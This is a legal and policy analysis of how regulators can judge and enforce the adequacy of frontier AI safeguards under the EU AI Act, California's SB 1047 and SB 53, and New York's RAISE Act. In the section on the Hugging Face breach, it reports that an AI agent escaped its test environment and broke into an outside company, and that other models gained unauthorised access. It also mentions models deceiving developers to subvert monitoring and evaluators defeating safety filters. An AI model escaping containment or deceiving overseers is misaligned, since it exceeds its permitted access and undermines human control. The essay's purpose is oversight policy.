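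The Office must evaluate a model before it can request mitigation. An unconvincing Model Report or an alarming news story could justify opening an evaluation, but could not support a request for mitigation by itself. The Act doesn't define "serious and substantiated concern". On an ordinary reading, the Office needs evidence of a substantial danger, which is more than the panel's "reason to suspect" and less than proof that harm is likely. It doesn't have to show that anyone has misused the model, that the developer departed from its own framework, or even that the developer broke the Act.

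The model of the invented developer described earlier scored 52% on a biology test, below the 60% tier for stronger safeguards even with a 5-point margin. Suppose the Commission's experts retrain the model to stop refusing and it scores 64%. They then get past the developer's ordinary filter in nine out of ten attempts. On that evidence, the Office could ask for a stronger filter and identity checks. The developer could offer the serious defence that the test covers textbook knowledge and measures little of the ability to make a virus. Showing that it had applied its own tier and margin correctly would not be enough, because neither appears in Article 93.

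The article gives the Commission two other powers. It can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative, but not with Article 55, which covers systemic risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, provided only that the request is necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the article requires less to justify requesting a recall than requesting a better filter. Proportionality should prevent that result in most cases, since a recall is not necessary if a better filter would deal with the danger.

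These are called requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one. The Commission can use a request to turn the vague duty in Article 55 into a specific instruction, such as to introduce identity checks by 1 March for everyone using advanced biology features. If the developer ignores the instruction, the Commission can fine it without having to prove that the original safeguards breached Article 55.

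The developer also has procedural rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the Act borrows them from Article 18 of an EU regulation on product safety checks. Article 18 requires authorities to give reasons and normally to allow a company at least 10 working days to respond before they act.

The Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the developer before making a request. If the developer offers to add mitigations, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. As in the TikTok Lite case, that could protect the public quickly but leave other companies without a ruling on how much mitigation is enough.

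### Urgent orders and fines

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* (first-sight) finding of an infringement and does not have to carry out an Article 92 evaluation first. A developer would probably object that Article 93 contains no such power and that the Commission cannot give itself one through procedural rules. That objection has some force, and a court may have to decide it.

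The Commission needs stronger grounds to fine a developer for weak safeguards than to request better ones. It must find that the developer intentionally or negligently broke a provision of the Act, such as the duty in Article 55 to mitigate systemic risks. This requires the Commission to judge the adequacy of the safeguards a second time, looking back at what the developer did and should have known. If the developer's own testers had repeatedly beaten the filter before release, negligence would be fairly easy to argue. If the Commission's experts discovered an attack that nobody had foreseen, the same filter might justify a request for mitigation but no fine.

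Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The draft rules allowed 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The developer can see the documents cited against it, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the evidence under confidentiality terms. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each information request or other investigative step restarts the five-year period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

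### What signing the Code changes

A signatory can expect an easier inquiry. Christoph notes that the Commission's guidelines offer signatories increased trust, while non-signatories can expect more requests and will have to supply more detail. But Articles 92 and 93 do not exempt signatories. A signatory is also more exposed in one respect, because its Model Report gives the Office a detailed account to test.

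When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. The article doesn't say that these commitments always lower the fine. A developer that kept its commitments has a good argument for a smaller fine, but one that signed a code and then ignored its own failed tests would have a much weaker argument. The Commission might even cite that developer's commitments as evidence that it knew what was expected of it.

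### How closely the courts would look

The CJEU has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. It has less freedom to replace a regulator's technical assessment with its own, because EU law gives regulators some discretion over complex questions.

That discretion has limits. In *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the CJEU held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and can support the conclusion. In the invented case, a court would ask whether the experts tested the version that customers use, whether they left out results that favoured the developer, and how a score of 64% supports a concern about a virus attack, but it would not repeat the biology test. The Office should pass such a review if it has documented its tests well, even if another expert would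 have set the threshold at 70%.

### The first requests for information

The Office first used Article 91 in August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers before the Office, dates the requests to Monday 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the first requests must have been earlier, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

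Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the safety requests asked developers how they protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor an AI can steal the model. The Commission also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler.

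The Office can use each of these questions to judge adequacy. For example, if a developer answers that it gave outside evaluators three days with a model and no way to switch off its filters, the Office can ask whether anyone could have found a serious weakness in that time. Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the Commission also sent guidance on how to conduct external evaluations. Developers therefore now have an official benchmark for at least part of their testing.

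Virkkunen said about 10 companies had received requests on safety and about 20 on copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq had reported more than 30 recipients for copyright alone, but her figures fit better with the total of over 30 requests that AFP reported in October, in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. She had told Euractiv that the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

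Mätzler reports that the requests were headed "Simple request for information". Mondaq says companies need not answer a simple request about finished AI systems, which the Act treats separately from models. Model developers cannot safely assume the same, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91. Euractiv suggests that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that did not reply.

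### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, but the Commission said little in public at first. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes an association of small technology companies complaining that Europe's response "has been silence".

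In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time that developers put their affairs in order and got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). He also said the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on what developers told it.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the information requests to the breaches. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the report as saying that the Office asked both companies for more because it judged the documents they had disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. These were probably the August requests, since the topics match. Under the compliance route in Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model when the information gathered through formal requests under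 Article 91 is insufficient, and voluntary disclosures don't count.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Act can be enforced "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Article 55 partly supports him, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. But the duty falls on companies that put models on the EU market, so the Commission's case would be stronger if the agents ran on a model already on sale there, and much weaker if they ran on one that was never released.

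As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an Article 92 evaluation, a request for mitigation or a fine against a model developer. AFP reported that the EU had tested Anthropic's Mythos model after US export controls delayed the testing for months, but it did not report that the Office had used its formal powers to do so. An EU official admitted that such a delay could happen again.

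### Staff and outside experts

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited by Soares. Its compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team 38. AFP gave a total of about 125 in October, without explaining the difference. If the safety team looked only at the roughly 10 companies that received the safety requests, it would have fewer than four people per company. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A Pour Demain report cited by Christoph recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

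According to Verdict, the scientific panel adds 60 independent experts, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the Office's lead scientific adviser. The Office can also hire evaluators, but few people can test the most advanced models well. Some of the best will have worked for the companies that make these models, so the rule on recent contracts could disqualify them.

Developers face a similar shortage of the external evaluators that the Code requires. In July 2026 the Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and discussed it with experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should have expertise in the relevant danger and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The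 Office says these are its current views and may change. Even so, they make it harder for a developer to present a friendly consultant's work as independent evidence.

### Enforcing against definitions that developers write

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access to models will not be enough, because the Office has little power over the definitions it is enforcing against. Developers decide what counts as safe, what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing. They often present these decisions as technical, but the decisions are partly judgements about which mistakes to risk.

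One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. That is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. With invented numbers, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40, fails 35 and refuses 25. Counting refusals as successes gives:

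40 + 25 = 65%.

Counting them as failures gives 40%. If a tier starts at 60%, only the first method triggers stronger safeguards. Another developer could choose the second method, and an official who compared only the two final scores would not notice that the methods differed.

Martino Lena wants the Office to publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers make such choices. Each developer would then have to record what it decided and why. The list would not prescribe any choice, but officials could use the records to compare developers and challenge the outliers.

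Regnier responded to broader criticism of the Act by saying that the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and have already made developers give information to regulators, but he declined to give AFP any details. The Commission's test environments and its guidance on external evaluation are a better answer to that criticism. An official with access to the weights does not have to choose how to count those 25 refusals, because evaluators can retrain the model to attempt the tasks and see how many it solves. The Office has also started to contest parts of developers' frameworks, including clauses that relax safeguards on the grounds that rival models are just as risky.

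Martino Lena's criticism applies most strongly to the dialogues and information requests, where the Office works mainly with material that developers have prepared. It applies less to a formal evaluation, because the criterion in Article 93 is serious concern about a systemic risk, with no reference to the developer's own tiers. But an evaluation cannot show how much risk is too much. If the Office thinks a developer has accepted too much, it will have to make that judgement itself and defend it in court.

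## Reasonable care as a standard in US state bills

American courts have long decided how much precaution is enough, mostly in negligence cases. A company must compensate people it injures by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a prudent actor would take given the likelihood and severity of harm. Two state bills would have applied much the same standard to frontier AI. California's governor vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. New York's legislature passed the second, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but the state later replaced the bill's safeguard duty with a duty to write and follow a framework.

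### The Hand formula

The best-known statement of the standard comes from a court case about a shipping accident. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the barge sank.

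Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He said that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution when:

B < P × L.

Hand put no figures on these variables. He held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, because the harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly moving barges. But he accepted that attendants must go ashore at times, since a barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

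Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so the useful comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the expected harm it prevents. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack that does $10 billion of damage. A filter costing $20 million a year would halve that chance:

- expected harm without the filter: 1% × $10 billion = $100 million;
- expected harm with the filter: 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million;
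- expected harm prevented: $50 million.

The filter prevents more harm than it costs, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If the chance of an attack were only 0.1%, however, the filter would reduce the expected harm from $10 million to $5 million. Since the filter costs $20 million, the developer could then reasonably leave it out.

The filter's cost equals the expected harm at an annual probability of 0.4%, or one in 250. A court would therefore have to decide whether the true probability was above or below 0.4%, and it could not determine this from any record of past attacks. The burden is also uncertain. If the filter also blocked $40 million worth of legitimate chemistry work, its full cost would be $60 million, and the developer could leave it out even at the 1% estimate.

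The formula works better for cheap safeguards. If an equally effective filter costs $1 million, the break-even probability falls to 0.02%. Both estimates are above that, so the developer should install the filter and the court does not have to choose between the estimates.

### When the whole industry is careless

A developer might defend its safeguards by pointing out that its competitors do no more. Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges passed a safe anchorage in fair weather, then met a gale off New Jersey, where two of the barges sank. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed an evening forecast that would have sent them to shelter. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with receivers.

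Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent. But he wrote that an entire industry may be slow to adopt a useful device, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". A receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, so the tugs should have had one.

This matters for AI because there are so few frontier developers. The EU Code defines "best practice" by what those companies accept, but an American court could find that all of them were careless.

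### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", chiefly mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, relied heavily on negligence law. Before releasing a model, a developer had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm. The bill also prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable such harm.

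An earlier draft of SB 1047, reproduced by LegiPlex, let developers claim an exemption if they could give reasonable assurance that a model had no hazardous capability. The final bill used reasonable care instead. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and does not require a developer to prevent every harm.

The bill also required a written safety protocol, much as SB 53 now requires a framework. But the protections in the protocol had to be good enough to meet the duty of reasonable care if the developer carried them out successfully. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider:

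- the quality of the protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether the protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive". A developer that followed a poor protocol perfectly would do well on adherence but could still lose on the protocol's quality. The comparison with competitors counts as evidence but doesn't settle the matter, which fits Hand's approach to industry custom.

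Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and send the attorney general a signed statement assessing the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm. A state agency would have issued yearly guidance, which could have made the meaning of "reasonable" more specific over time.

The attorney general could seek a civil penalty only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computation cost $200 million, the limits would be $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order, and could seek an order before anyone had been harmed.

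### The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it

New York's bill was shorter and in some ways stricter. Under the June 2025 text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a large developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model, and could not deploy the model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under the bill, critical harm meant that 100 or more people were killed or seriously injured, or that damage reached $1 billion, because of certain weapons or because of crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention.

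The RAISE Act's safeguard duty left out the words "take reasonable care", which could matter to a developer that made an honest mistake. Suppose a company tests its filter thoroughly but misses an attack that nobody had thought of. Under the equivalent duty in SB 1047, the company could argue that it had taken reasonable care. Under the RAISE Act, the attorney general could respond that the safeguards still left an unreasonable risk, and the company would then argue that a court should judge the risk by what anyone could have known at the time. SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk raised the same question about how to judge risk.

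The bill was more lenient toward developers when a third person did the harm. That harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented the harm. A developer could argue that a terrorist attack is a possible but not a probable consequence of releasing a model.

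The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, even without actual harm. The amended Act reduced these amounts to $1 million and $3 million. Even the original $10 million is half the yearly cost of the filter in the example above, so a developer that considered only the first fine might have preferred to pay it. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop the deployment, which might cost the developer much more.

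### Objections and replies

Critics complained that these standards were vague. The free-market Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to determine what counts as an unreasonable risk. That overstates the discretion, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a court. But developers would still have had to choose safeguards without knowing what a court would accept.

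The RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, compared the bill to requiring seatbelts and airbags. In New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), he called it the sort of commonsense safeguard people would expect from any company with a potentially dangerous product. The comparison helps explain why a legislature might act before an accident, but it doesn't answer the complaint about vagueness, because carmakers can look up what a seatbelt must do, while the RAISE Act didn't specify what a filter must do.

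Hindsight is another difficulty, because after an attack has killed thousands of people, a jury may find it hard to believe that the risk ever looked like 0.1%. Hand had better evidence in the tugboat case. Four other tows had taken shelter after hearing a milder forecast that morning, and their masters had decided without knowing how the storm would turn out. A court could use competitors' decisions in the same way. If several developers had held back models with similar test results, a developer that released its model could hardly argue that the danger was obvious only in hindsight.

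Business groups worried that the duty would discourage releases. The California Chamber of Commerce said that SB 1047 "would have stifled AI innovation". A California State Assembly committee analysis had called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train.

The objection is stronger for models that anyone can download. SB 1047 would have required developers to take care with many modified copies of their models as well as the originals. A company that published its weights would have had to consider what strangers might do after removing the safeguards. Some companies would probably have kept their weights private, which is good or bad depending on how dangerous the model is.

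### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill didn't account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and didn't mention reasonable care.

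Newsom did agree with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that there should be "severe consequences for bad actors". The bill would have let the attorney general hold developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and whose duties depend no more on where people use the model than the vetoed bill's did. He had criticised these features most directly, but SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care. That suggests liability may have mattered more to the veto than his message indicates, though SB 53 also dropped other burdens, such as the yearly audits.

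### LabMD and the limits of a vague order

US data-security regulators have more experience applying a reasonableness standard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against "unfair" business practices, and it has treated unreasonably weak data security as such a practice.

*LabMD v. FTC* concerned a laboratory that tested for cancer. Around 2005, someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a file with the personal information of 9,300 people, including names, dates of birth and social security numbers. A security company downloaded the file in 2008, tried to sell LabMD its services, and later arranged for the FTC to receive a copy.

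The FTC found that LabMD had failed to train its staff, assess its risks and monitor its network adequately. It ordered the company to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. A federal appeals court set the order aside in 2018.

Judge Tjoflat's opinion in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* assumed, without deciding, that the FTC could treat negligent security as an unfair practice. It objected to the FTC's order because the order required LabMD to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". Tjoflat imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD had not adopted some measure, x. LabMD's expert says that a reasonable program doesn't need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert says that it does. Since x isn't in the order, the court has no basis for choosing between them. If the court adds x anyway, the FTC may come back for y and then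 z, until the court is managing the company's computer network.

He thought a narrow order to stop employees installing unauthorised programs might have been easy to enforce. The law firm Debevoise's briefing *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) noted that most of the FTC's existing data-security orders had similarly broad requirements, and that the agency might need to tailor future orders to the specific deficiencies it found.

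The case is limited evidence against reasonable care, because the court did not hold that reasonableness is too vague a standard for judging a company's past conduct. An attorney general who won a case under SB 1047 could have collected a penalty for past carelessness without raising the problem Tjoflat identified. To change the developer's future conduct, the attorney general would have needed an order requiring something specific, such as checking the identity of everyone who uses advanced biology features. The EU's AI Office can request specific measures of this kind under Article 93.

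### New York's SHIELD Act

New York has tried to make it easier to predict what counts as reasonable data security. The state's SHIELD Act, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Data security protections*, requires businesses that hold New Yorkers' private information to maintain "reasonable safeguards". Many states have similar duties, but the SHIELD Act also sets out detailed ways to comply, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

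A business that follows certain other security rules, such as the federal rules on health data, complies without having to prove separately that its safeguards are reasonable. Other businesses can comply by adopting a program with administrative, technical and physical safeguards, such as training staff, testing key controls and destroying old data. A small business can adapt its safeguards to its size and the sensitivity of its data. Only the attorney general can enforce the duty.

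The second way to comply still leaves room for argument, because each group of safeguards must itself be "reasonable". An official can easily see whether a company tests its controls, but may have to argue about whether it tests them well enough. The hospital has more certainty because detailed rules for it already exist. No comparably established rules exist for a frontier developer's filters against misuse, so a legislature that copied the SHIELD Act would first need an agency or standards body to write them.

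### Safe harbours from liability

None of the three frontier AI laws that states have enacted requires developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic risk. Some recent bills would have gone further by protecting developers from negligence claims. Such protection is called a safe harbour when it depends on stated conditions.

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury described this protection as an affirmative defence, which a developer would have to raise in court. A certifier might know more about AI safety than a jury, but victims would have depended on the quality of its review. By the time the legislature approved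 the bill in August 2026, its sponsor was presenting it as a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). The bill tracker GovBuddy (2026) lists it as signed into law.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would require much less of developers in return for protection from liability. A frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). The developer must also have published safety and transparency reports, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026). PPC Land reports that the bill was still in a Senate committee in April 2026. It is separate from SB 315, which Illinois enacted.

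Suppose a developer leaves out the $20 million filter because it underestimates the danger, when careful testing would have put the chance of an attack at 1%. The developer is negligent under the Hand formula. But recklessness normally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so SB 3444 would probably protect this developer as long as it had published its reports. A developer whose own testers had repeatedly bypassed its safeguards would be more likely to lose that protection.

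Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills in New York and Rhode Island to increase developers' liability, told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 offered "near total protection" in exchange for "a very weak requirement". OpenAI supported the bill's approach, saying it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people have the technology.

### Negligence law where a statute is silent

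A statute without a reasonable-care duty does not by itself abolish negligence claims. SB 1047 and New York's June 2025 RAISE Act both expressly preserved other law, so victims could have brought an ordinary negligence claim even under the RAISE Act, which gave them no right to sue for breaches of the Act itself.

A victim would have to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness was a legal cause of the harm. Causation could be hard to prove if the attacker had also used textbooks, a laboratory and other AI models. According to Tech Policy Press, a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously.

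Complying with a disclosure law might not help the developer much either. In the tugboat case, Hand gave no weight to a federal statute on ships' radios because it concerned transmitters for calling for help, whereas the tugs lacked receivers. A court could similarly decide that a law about publishing a framework does not determine how good a filter must be.

But victims can usually sue for damages only after the harm has happened, and a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose the developer in the first example has assets of $2 billion and no insurance. The filter reduces the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by half a percentage point, but the developer can lose only its $2 billion:

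0.5% × $2 billion = $10 million.

The filter costs $20 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm to the public, but it saves the developer only $10 million in expected liability. A developer that cared only about money would not pay for the filter, even if the developer were certain to lose every lawsuit. Both bills allowed the attorney general to go to court before the model's release, so the attorney general would not have to rely on the developer's fear of being sued.

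## California SB 53: publishing a safeguard plan and keeping to it

Section 22757.12 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek a penalty from one that does not. It is much less clear what the attorney general could do about a framework that was too weak from the start.

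### What the framework must cover

The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The document must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. Three of them bear directly on the strength of its safeguards:

- defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, possibly with several tiers;
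- applying mitigations based on the results of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

The other topics are technical standards and best practice, outside assessors, updates to the framework, security for unreleased model weights, safety incidents, internal governance, and the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around the people and systems overseeing it.

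The act therefore treats adequacy only as a topic that the developer must address. A framework could, for example, describe a review in which three executives read the test results before each release and vote on whether the mitigations are adequate. The act doesn't give the executives a standard to apply, and if they vote no, the company has to hold the model back only if its framework says so. Under the EU Code, by contrast, a signatory can proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

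An extremely thin framework might still break the law. If a developer published a page saying only that it took safety seriously and applied mitigations as it saw fit, the attorney general could argue that the page contained no "protocols" and so wasn't a framework. The act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and in its findings the legislature mentions due care in proportion to the risk. But in the same finding the legislature says it intends to create more transparency, and a developer that clearly describes a weak filter has been transparent. The attorney general's argument would probably succeed against an empty framework, but not against one that describes weak safeguards in specific terms.

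Developers can also choose which of their promises to make legally binding. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a separate compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. She says the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them, while the company's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. If she is right, the attorney general can enforce much less of what Anthropic has promised than a reader of that policy might assume.

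### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The act sets no standard for judging the justification. A developer that raised its biology threshold from 60% to 75% could justify the change by saying that its competitors use 75%. The attorney general could sue if that statement were false, but not because it was a poor reason.

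The 30-day period for publishing changes also leaves unclear whether a change can take effect before it is published. Suppose a developer drops a safeguard from its framework on 1 March, releases a model without it on 2 March and publishes the change on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the published version still applied on 2 March, because the act requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The developer would answer that the 30-day period makes sense only if a change can take effect before publication.

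### What the public and the state get to see

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. The developer can include this information in a system card, which developers commonly publish with a new model. Because summaries are enough, the report can be much less detailed than a Model Report under the EU Code.

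The developer can redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act doesn't expressly entitle the attorney general to see that text.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The Office must restrict access to these summaries, and the public-records law doesn't apply to them. The act doesn't authorize the Office to reject an assessment or order stronger safeguards.

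Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If a model escapes its developer's control without killing or injuring anyone, the escape generally counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived the developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 might therefore not qualify.

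### False and misleading statements

A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not make such a statement about whether it has followed its framework. The act exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company that sincerely claimed its filter worked but had never tested it would have trouble relying on this exemption.

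The ban on misleading statements gives the attorney general a limited way to challenge weak safeguards. Suppose a developer writes that its filter reliably blocks questions about dangerous viruses, although its own testers got past the filter in nine attempts out of ten. The attorney general can prove the statement was misleading without deciding how good the filter should have been. A company that wrote only "we filter harmful requests" would face much less legal risk, so the ban also gives developers a reason to claim less about how well their safeguards work.

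### What the attorney general can sue over

Section 22757.15 lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty from a large developer that:

- fails to publish or send a document the act requires, or publishes one that doesn't comply, for example because it omits one of the ten topics;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

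The list omits the yearly review. But the framework must describe how the developer revisits it, so missing a review would usually breach the framework.

A developer doesn't break the act by setting its threshold too high, choosing a filter that most chemistry students could defeat, or deciding on poor evidence that its mitigations are adequate, as long as its framework permits those choices and the developer describes them truthfully. The act also omits the express power that SB 1047 would have given the attorney general to ask a court to stop a release.

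The penalty for a violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. The act has no rule for counting violations. If a company uses a model for 60 days without a safeguard its framework requires, that could be one violation or, on a more aggressive reading, 60.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Someone injured in an attack cannot claim damages under the act, although it leaves ordinary negligence claims open. A safety group that finds a broken promise can only publicise it or complain to the state.

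Employees have one private right to sue under the act. Staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents can go to court if the company retaliates against them for a protected disclosure. Protected disclosures include telling the attorney general that the company has broken the act. They also include reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has fully followed its framework. An engineer who thinks an approved filter is ineffective can therefore report it. The attorney general might have no grounds to sue, but could pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

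### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of these rules came within six weeks of the act taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

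The rule in dispute is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company last updated on 15 April 2025, before SB 53 existed as law. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page of product documentation, links to that version as the framework for GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. The row of its table for models with High cybersecurity capability reads, in outline:

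| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model automates whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful software flaws |
| Associated risk | Many more cyberattacks. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its ability to manage every other risk |
| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |

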